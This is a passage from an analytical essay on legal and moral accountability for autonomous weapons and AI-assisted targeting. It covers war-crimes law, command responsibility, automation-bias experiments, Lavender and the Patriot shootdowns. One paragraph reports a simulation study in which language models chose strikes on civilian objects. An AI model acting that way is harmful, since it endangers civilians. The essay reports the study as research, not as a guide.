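In all three cases the US armed forces investigated their own people, which may explain some of the leniency. An independent prosecutor would also have struggled, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to attack them, and someone who believes a hospital is an insurgent post does not have that intent.

Heller (2023), a legal scholar who defends the use of some autonomous weapons, gives the example of a soldier who fires on a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank. The soldier is not guilty of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. A judge may doubt that a very strange mistake was honest, but a judge who accepts that it was cannot convict the soldier for carelessness alone. The rule covers a large share of civilian deaths in war. Heller cites one estimate that mistaken identity caused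 half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths there and in Iraq.

A country's own military law can go further. In April 2002 an American pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar and killed four of them. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter, then dropped the charge and dealt with the case as a disciplinary matter. A general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. American commanders could therefore have charged people with careless killing at Kunduz, but they went further against Schmidt, who had killed allied soldiers.

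A foreign or international court could take the case, but only if it chooses to. Afghanistan joined the International Criminal Court in 2003, so the court had jurisdiction over both Afghan strikes, but in September 2021 its prosecutor announced he would concentrate on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Suppose the drone that destroyed the farmer's truck also killed the farmer. A prosecutor would look first at whoever sent it. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, crimes before the International Criminal Court usually require intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have taken that phrase to mean that the result must be virtually certain.

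A commander who deliberately included farm trucks in the target category is guilty, and using a machine makes no difference. A commander who knew that the software mistook every farm truck for a gun truck, and sent it over farmland, is probably guilty too. But Article 30 of the Rome Statute seems not to cover a commander who knew only that this might happen, which is recklessness, or one who never asked, which is negligence.

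Recklessness is hard to distinguish from knowledge when a weapon has a measured error rate. If one in three of the people a system flags is a civilian, a commander who sends ten drones after ten flagged people is reckless about each launch but practically certain that the operation as a whole will kill a civilian. It could matter a great deal whether a court judged each launch separately or the whole operation.

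Even certainty might not be enough, because the commander can say that the drones were directed at fighters and that the civilians died through error. Launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm to civilians is a separate crime, but that crime was meant for bystanders, and the farmer was not a bystander, because the drone aimed at his truck. Bo reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the lawyer Paola Gaeta has also questioned whether an attack that results from a system's failure counts as the user's act at all.

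Other courts have not required the accused to be certain that a crime would result. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Its appeal judges held in 2004, in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, that a commander is guilty of ordering a crime only if he was aware of a substantial likelihood that the order would lead to one. Judges at the International Criminal Court accepted a form of recklessness in an early case, but later panels rejected it.

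A national court that followed the Yugoslav tribunal might therefore convict a commander whom the International Criminal Court would acquit. One chance in three of killing a civilian could well count as a substantial likelihood. Bo expects prosecutors in cases involving AI to rely more on what the accused knew about risks, because few of them will have wanted civilians dead.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

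Command responsibility may offer a way round the problem, because a military commander can be liable for crimes they should have known about. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) first argues that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later calls it a key way of holding commanders to account.

The first position is right about the machine itself. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed by a commander's forces. A drone can't commit a crime because it has no mens rea, and a commander can't punish it. Heller notes that nearly all scholars on both sides of the debate agree, except Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias.

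Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the machine. If a lieutenant deliberately sends the drone to kill farmers, the colonel who knew and did nothing is liable, just as if the lieutenant had used a rifle. The prosecutor might not need to identify the lieutenant. Heller cites the Yugoslav tribunal's case against Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, in which the judges held it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under his control.

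It is harder to say what should put the colonel on notice. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out that the Blaškić appeal judges also rejected negligence as the test for command responsibility, and required that a commander had information warning of offences. Article 28 is stricter on military commanders, but Malik and colleagues caution that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm is done.

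A warning that the drone makes mistakes may not be enough either. Suppose the colonel has read a report that the software confuses farm trucks with gun trucks. The report gives notice of a fault, but Article 28 requires notice of a subordinate's crime. The lieutenant commits no crime by launching the drone without having seen the report. If the lieutenant has seen it and launches anyway, that is reckless, but whether it is a crime, and therefore whether the colonel is liable under Article 28, depends on the dispute over Article 30. A prosecutor would do better to charge the colonel with ordering the attack, in a court that accepts recklessness.

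### The people who wrote the software

Heller argues that when many people are involved with a weapon, it may be easier to find someone who is guilty. In his example, a drone mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who had tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

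The International Criminal Court probably would not convict the programmer. An accomplice normally has to assist someone else's crime, and the officer has not committed one. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of helping the crime, and this programmer presumably wanted to finish a product. A court can convict someone who commits a crime through an innocent person, but the programmer would still need the mens rea and considerable control over what happened, and someone who does not know where the drone will fly has little control.

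Developers can also argue that their work lacked the connection with an armed conflict that a war crime requires, since they may have finished the software years before the war began, for a different customer. They can add that nobody could have predicted what a system that learns from data would do in combat. These defences are weaker for a company that updates its software every week during a war, using reports from the front. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced the businessman Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to the SS and he knew the SS was using it to kill prisoners. A developer who knew as much about a customer's plans could expect to be prosecuted, but very few developers will know that much.

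Relatives can try to sue the manufacturer instead. Some relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that had built the *Vincennes*'s combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to the people the ship fired at, even those the crew had mistaken for an enemy. Human Rights Watch predicted in 2015 that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would probably all escape liability for what fully autonomous weapons do. The *Vincennes* ruling suggests that the prediction is right about manufacturers in American courts.

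### What evidence is left

Every criminal charge depends on showing what somebody knew, and investigators usually work this out from records and interviews. Tapes from the *Vincennes* let investigators reconstruct the last minutes second by second and see that the crew's memories were wrong. For the Kabul strike, they had the drone's video.

A drone that flies without a link sends nothing back, and its warhead may destroy its computer. If the computer survives, as one did in Zaporizhzhia, its files may show what the drone could attack, but not who approved the target types, what tests had revealed or whether anyone had warned the commander. The attacker has that information in mission files, test reports and messages. So even if the victims' government has the wreckage, the attacker's government may hold nearly all the evidence of mens rea. An army can also encrypt the drone's computer, which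 would leave investigators with even less evidence.

Heller finds it hard to imagine that a person could use an autonomous weapon to commit a deliberate war crime without leaving a trace of the order or the programming. That is plausible for an army that investigates itself honestly, but a foreign prosecutor may never see that trace.

Many proposals would therefore require armies to keep logs. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, wants records of design, programming, testing, deployment and operational decisions. These would help even when the drone sends nothing back, because most are made before launch. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes imputing accountability to people when forensic evidence is unreliable. A criminal court can't do this without abandoning the presumption of innocence, but a compensation scheme could presume that the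 army was at fault if it had kept no logs.

### When the state has to pay

The state is the easiest party to connect with the farmer's death. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Malik and colleagues argue that if those forces fielded the weapon, it doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. When the state's own army launched the weapon, the machine's actions seem attributable to the state even if nobody specifically directed them, though the Lieber Institute thinks undirected actions are difficult to attribute. Wreckage will often show whose drone it was.

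The farmer's family would still have to show that the state broke a rule. If the air force tested the drone properly and took every feasible precaution, the state may have broken none. If the air force sent a drone that could not distinguish farm trucks from gun trucks, using it over farmland was probably unlawful in itself. The family would then need a court that could hear the case, and states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italy even for massacres in the Second World War. Lawsuits in the attacking state's own courts may fail for the same reasons as those brought by relatives of the passengers on Flight 655, or because the evidence is classified.

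In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a different approach, "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. A state would pay for serious harm its autonomous weapons did to civilians, without anyone having to prove that an official was at fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks, because current law gives most victims nothing. The families in Kabul and Kunduz could have claimed compensation under that version without proving negligence.

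Such a rule would also give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, and the more they owed for each death, the stronger that reason would be. Suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks with single-use drones and expects to kill 50 civilians by mistake, but a better sensor would halve that number. If the army owes 200,000 dollars for each death, the sensor saves it 5 million dollars and is worth up to 5,000 dollars per drone. If it owes only 3,000 dollars, the sum the wounded nurse in Kunduz received, the sensor is worth up to 75 dollars per drone.

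Iraq paid compensation on a similar basis after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. A United Nations commission awarded about 52 billion dollars for losses the invasion had caused, and claimants did not have to show that the attack that harmed them had broken the laws of war. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council took the money from Iraq's oil sales. No state has accepted a general duty of this kind for its own future wars, and governments that refuse to admit liability even in a single case seem unlikely to accept one.

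### The dispute between Heller and Bo

Autonomous weapons cause some deaths for which no court could convict anyone. Heller accepts this but argues that it is a reason to ban them only if the gap in accountability is larger than when only humans fight. A soldier who kills by honest mistake commits no war crime, and neither does that soldier's commander. He thinks critics must therefore show that machines would make such mistakes more often than soldiers do, and that they have mostly looked only at the machines' faults.

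Bo objects that nobody can make this comparison cleanly. People choose and label the data from which a machine learns, and the machine's output then shapes what other people decide. A mistake can pass between people and the machine several times, and an operator's error may be the almost inevitable result of how others designed the system. There are also few statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target. Bo adds that courts may blame the wrong person. In aviation, pilots still took most of the blame for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. When Bo wrote, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

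The *Vincennes* case gives each of them some support. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers, which had the altitude right when the crew had it wrong. This is the kind of human failure Heller has in mind. But the transponder equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so the sailor had to adjust it by hand, and the large screens the captain watched could not show altitude. The inquiry blamed the crew's stress and also recommended changes to the displays. Bo is right that the errors were connected, but investigators could tell them apart because the ship had recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed. How well investigators can separate human and machine errors depends largely on what the military records.

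Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that some armies will replace soldiers outright, and that whether mixed teams make more mistakes is an empirical question. He does not address Bo's other argument, that the existing gap is no more inevitable than the new one. He can accept that argument without giving up his own, since a government could permit the weapons and also hold states liable for mistakes. But his test requires only that a weapon do no worse, which would let armies keep a very low standard. If nobody answers in court for the 342 deaths in these three cases, almost any weapon could pass that test.

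The record supports Heller on criminal trials for honest mistakes, because there have been no convictions for machines to reduce. It supports Heller less on measures short of a trial. The military questioned the crew of the *Vincennes* under formal procedures and reprimanded officers over Kunduz. Those inquiries depended on people who could describe what they had seen and why they fired, and there may be no such person after an attack by an unlinked drone.

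Deliberate killings are a greater worry. Heller observes that soldiers often murder civilians, and a machine that could not be ordered to attack people it had identified as civilians would prevent some of those murders. A commander who wanted villagers dead could still give a drone a very broad target category and blame the deaths on a malfunction. A prosecutor would need the mission file to disprove this, and the commander's own army would hold that file.

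## Does a human who approves the machine's choice really decide?

Armies mostly use AI to recommend targets and leave a person to approve them. In March 2026, during the war on Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. An investigator can ask the person who approved an attack why they did so, but the answer will explain little if they approved it without assessing the target themselves.

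### What approval requires

Suppose the air force in the invented strike uses software that flags the militia's house, and an officer must approve the target before the pilot takes off. The approval is a decision only if the officer would probably have refused if the software had been wrong. To be able to do that, the officer needs time to check the recommendation, information that does not come from the software, and a real option to say no.

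The time an officer needs depends on what must be checked. Ten seconds of live video may be enough to notice children in a courtyard, but not to find out that the software relied on six-day-old footage. More time helps little if the officer can only reread the software's own file. The officer is hardly free to refuse if approving takes one click while refusing takes a written justification, or if a commander holds refusals against the officer.

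An army can't use its officers' refusal rate to prove that they are really deciding. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. An officer who rejects ten at random will on average stop one wrong attack and nine justified ones, so 10 per cent of the approved targets will still be wrong, the same share as before the review. An officer with fresh video might also reject ten, but eight of those might be wrong, leaving two errors among the 90 approved targets.

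### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They were then shown one of the photographs without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participants answered again, and they then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, but had not told them that the robot's responses were random.

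In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In those cases, the accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1 per cent before the advice to 53.8 per cent after it. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 66.7 per cent of such decisions, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Whether the machine looked or behaved like a person made little difference. People changed their identification 65.1 per cent of the time even when the machine displayed its advice in a text box.

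These are large effects, but the participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had seen each symbol for less than a second, their average confidence was about 55 per cent, and they never learned whether the robot had been right. Suppose someone thinks they have a 55 per cent chance of being right and that the robot is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the robot will be right in about 66 per cent of their disagreements, so it makes sense to switch. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was any good. An approving officer therefore also needs to know how often the software is wrong in similar conditions.

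The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice. That may help, but their participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They changed 23 per cent of them. This figure includes cases where the adviser agreed with them, so if the adviser disagreed about half the time, participants changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

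People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the moderate group to beginners' overconfidence. But the advice was often correct, so switching was often right, and people's background in AI explained very little of the variation in their answers.

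In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

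The cadets' training may explain this gap, but so may other differences between the groups. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. They also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent right. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those may not fully measure a group's ability at the task. Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting *correct* advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of trials.

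Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* crew's attack on an airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, but the Navy's inquiry suggests that the crew misread or overlooked their displays rather than distrusted them.

Participants in the easier aircraft rounds gave way much less often than Holbrook's, probably because they could see the evidence for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol. An Australian Army Research Centre paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, fits this explanation. In simple battlefield situations, where people trusted what they saw, AI assistance did not significantly affect whether they chose to shoot.

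### Who feels responsible

People who don't feel that a decision is theirs may take less care over it. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions the sense of agency. They often measure it by asking people to estimate the short delay between pressing a button and hearing a tone. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they have chosen freely, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

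In *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns giving orders, carrying them out and receiving painful shocks. People who obeyed an order to give a shock had a weaker sense of agency than those who chose freely, and so did the people who gave such orders. The people giving orders therefore did not take on the sense of agency that those obeying them lost.

An officer who passes on a machine's recommendation is in some ways an intermediary. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues ran two experiments, with 40 and 48 people. Participants either decided whether someone should receive a mild shock or passed on the experimenter's decision, and they earned five cents for each shock. Intermediaries rated their responsibility at about 56 per cent in both experiments, while those who decided rated theirs between 76 and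 86 per cent. The time estimates did not differ between the two roles, but the researchers could use the estimates of only 28 people.

Participants in both experiments could also refuse to pass on an order to give a shock, with no obvious penalty. Ten in each experiment refused some of these orders, and most of the others obeyed throughout. In the second experiment, people who gave orders to a robot felt more responsible than those who gave orders to a human, perhaps because they had nobody to share the responsibility with. The first experiment found no clear difference. In both experiments the robot only carried out orders, so the results don't show how responsible people feel when they pass on a machine's choice.

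*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation by having 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. In the hard cases, an attack could kill civilians but holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 when an AI advised them. It was 73.3 when they had fifteen seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had four.

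These drops are small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The researchers had expected people to rely more on the AI under time pressure, but they reported no effect from either the AI or the time limit on how often people attacked. In the same group's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked with an aggressive AI, a cautious one or none. The advice influenced their decisions in the hard cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. But an indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the hard cases, so how responsible people say they feel may not match their sense of having acted.

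People may also not notice how far a machine has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of 62 American cadets, about half shifted their choice in a moral dilemma after advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. Yet cadets with the robot adviser wrote things like "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and when they agreed with it they gave reasons of their own. An officer could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an inquiry that the decision was entirely theirs.

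### From volunteers to trained crews

Military experience seems to change these results, but not always in the same direction. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) found that civilian students and senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Junior cadets and privates showed no such difference, and the junior cadets' sense of agency seemed weak even when they chose freely. The study compared different people rather than following the same ones through training, so it can't establish that training caused the differences. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a private at a screen will react like an officer cadet.

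None of these experiments tested experienced targeting staff. A crew that has used the same software for months may know where it goes wrong, but may also be tired and under pressure to produce targets. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking its output.

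The percentages from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a real crew would approve a wrong target. The tendency to follow advice that can't be checked is much more likely to carry over to real crews. Time probably matters for them too. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues describe, people directing uncrewed vehicles noticed fewer of the software's mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

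### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the person was a man, because the groups had no women in their armed wings.

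The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If so, around 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Checking that a target is male can't catch most of these mistakes, for example when a man merely has the same name as a fighter or has been given a fighter's old telephone. Two of the officers said the army also allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

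The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said it assessed expected civilian harm individually for each strike.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The accounts may partly describe different steps, since approving a name is separate from approving the bombing of a particular house on a particular night. The claim about civilian deaths has more support. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October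 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

Time pressure may not explain the 20-second checks. The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and checking fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. If his account is accurate, his superiors could have asked him to look longer, and the checks were short because they required no more. In that case, the most important decisions were how many errors and civilian deaths to accept, and people well above him made them.

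### Approval at the pace of the Iran war

In his statement about Iran, Cooper said who gives the final approval but not what that person can check. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. Central Command presumably had more staff, and they had prepared many of the targets in advance. But it has not published how long its staff spent on each target, how often they refused one, or what they could consult besides the database. If the database is wrong, as it was at Minab, a human's final decision may be no safeguard.

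### The Patriot shootdowns and the moral crumple zone

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry published in 2004 found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had less information to go on.

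On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had in effect approved the attack without realising it.

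Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated aid, in an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. An inquiry that examined only the final minute would find that the crew fired on a friendly aircraft. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

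The Patriot crews could have become moral crumple zones, but none of their members seems to have faced a court martial. A civilian case shows more clearly how blame can fall on the operator. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she deserved some blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against safety drivers' complacency, which is a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs help.

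### What approval does for accountability

Approval can secure accountability when it meets the conditions for a real decision. An officer who has checked fresh video can explain what it showed and why the attack still seemed justified, and an investigator can compare that explanation with the recording. An officer who had 20 seconds and the software's own file can say only that the software recommended the target, so the bereaved family learns who approved the attack but very little about why.

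A human's approval may not give a court someone to punish, since an honest mistake is seldom a war crime. The officer who approved the target is more likely to face a reprimand or a ruined career. The approval may also protect everyone from blame. The commander can say that a trained officer approved the target, the officer can say that the system had passed its tests, and the manufacturer can say that its product only gave advice.

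An officer who knows they can't check a target, and approves it anyway without telling anyone, deserves some blame. But a junior officer who refuses every target they can't check will probably lose the job to someone who approves them, so more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. Suppose an officer works eight hours, a proper check takes 15 minutes, and the commander expects 200 approvals a day. The officer can check only 32 targets, so the other 168 are approved unchecked. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, about 17 of the unchecked approvals are errors, and the commander who set the number of approvals has accepted those errors, even if nobody calculated them.

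The people who choose the software also affect what the officer approves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models selected military actions. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, while Google's Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. Neither was a military system, and the labs have since replaced both. But at these rates, an official who chose LLaMA-3.1 over Gemini-2.5 for a real headquarters would have given its officers nearly four times as many such strikes to catch.

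An army could measure whether its officers catch the machine's mistakes. Airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners are paying attention. An army could similarly add false targets to the list an officer reviews during exercises, have the officer work at the pace it expects in war, and record how many false targets the officer rejects. If officers approved most of them, the commanders who kept that pace could not later claim that a human had been in control.

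## Is something lost even if a human can still be blamed?

Even if an air force could trace every death its drones cause to a commander who understood the risks and had to explain the launch, many critics would still want people to select the targets. Some fear what governments could do with weapons that always obey. Others think it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, however accurate it is, because it does not act for moral reasons.

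### Refusal as a check on power

On 16 March 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw US soldiers killing unarmed villagers at My Lai. He landed between some of the soldiers and a group of villagers sheltering in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they started shooting the villagers. The soldiers held back, and Thompson got other pilots to fly about ten people to safety. He then reported the killings, and a superior ordered the company to stop.

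A few soldiers on the ground refused to shoot, as some Israeli officers had on the day of the Kafr Qasim killings, but most carried on despite their legal duty to refuse.

Refusal has sometimes stopped governments too, because rulers who want to kill many people have needed many others to do it. In August 1991 officers of a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Two years earlier a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. But he went to prison, and other officers took the army into the city, where it killed at least several hundred people.

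Machines could remove even this unreliable check. Suppose a ruler needs 200 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 98 per cent. One refusal may save nobody, but it leaves a witness and may encourage others. If the ruler instead uses 200 drones that all run the same program, and that program has a 2 per cent chance of rejecting the order, there is a 98 per cent chance that every drone attacks.

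The danger extends beyond war. In its August working paper, the ICRC warned that police and security forces might also use autonomous weapons designed to target people, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Greater accuracy would not reduce this danger, since a drone that identified every protester correctly would make an order to use force against protesters easier to carry out.

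### Arkin's reply, and machines that decline orders

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that soldiers also murder, panic and take revenge. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of respondents agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

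*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the number of war crimes in the survey "staggering". That seems too strong, because only about one in ten respondents admitted mistreating non-combatants, and the question covered needless damage to property as well as hitting or kicking people. The survey gives stronger reason to doubt that soldiers will restrain one another, since so many said they would not report a killing.

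As Sparrow explains in *Robots and Respect*, Arkin expects machines to do better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can take risks to confirm a target that an army would not ask a soldier to take. Sparrow objects that soldiers are the wrong standard. An army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. The objection is right about murder and carelessness, but it doesn't answer Arkin about honest mistakes, because soldiers can't simply choose not to make them.

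The ICRC (2026) objects on more practical grounds that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. That is good evidence that advanced weapons don't make an army careful, but it can't show whether the same armies would have killed more civilians with cruder weapons.

Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules. Sparrow doubts that anyone could reduce ethics to such rules. He also rejects having the machine consult a human in difficult cases, because a machine that can't judge an ethical question can't be trusted to recognise one. But a crude rule might have been enough to prevent the killings at My Lai, where soldiers shot infants at close range.

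The harder problem is who controls the rules. A lieutenant like William Calley could not override the governor, but the government that owned the machines could rewrite it with one update. Such software might therefore be better than soldiers' consciences at preventing crimes that begin low in the chain of command, but worse at preventing those that begin at the top. A country could require several officials to approve any change to the software, but it would then depend on those officials to refuse, and they would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army.

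### Sparing a lawful target

Soldiers sometimes spare people they are entitled to kill. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell later wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. Philosophers call these "naked soldier" cases, after accounts Michael Walzer collected of soldiers who declined to shoot an enemy who was bathing or enjoying the sunshine.

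Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use such cases to argue that human judgement can't be turned into a program. A targeting system may correctly identify a combatant but miss whatever would make a person hesitate, because nobody can train it on every factor that might matter. Experienced people can notice such a factor without looking for it, even if they can't state the rule they are following.

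Wood and Rebera argue that a machine cannot consider whether it is wrong to shoot the bathing soldier, a question they leave open. That may be true of today's targeting systems, but it is risky to assume it of later ones. A system that learned from enough examples might predict fairly well when someone like Orwell would hold fire. It is less clear that an army would want the system to hold fire in those cases, since the law allows the shot and the enemy may be back in the trench the next day. Orwell could show mercy without asking his commanders, whereas a machine would hold fire only if they had allowed for it.

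Wood and Rebera accept some uses of systems that nobody can fully explain. They treat a commander's judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up, so a commander facing too many threats may hand some tasks to such a system, such as shooting down incoming missiles. They add that a commander who delegates tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left, because having more left would mean they had delegated too much. This is a strange standard for a battle, because a commander with so little in reserve can't cope with a surprise.

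### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments that they thought would hold however good the technology became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post by John Danaher, sets out one of them like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as rules.
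2. People can't write it down as rules.
3. Machines therefore can't exercise moral judgement.

Premise 2 draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Danaher objects to premise 1 because a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing the rules. That objection has become much stronger since 2015, because AI programs now do many things that nobody knows how to write rules for. But learned behaviour is harder to inspect, since a lawyer can read a list of rules before a war but can only test a trained system on a sample of cases.

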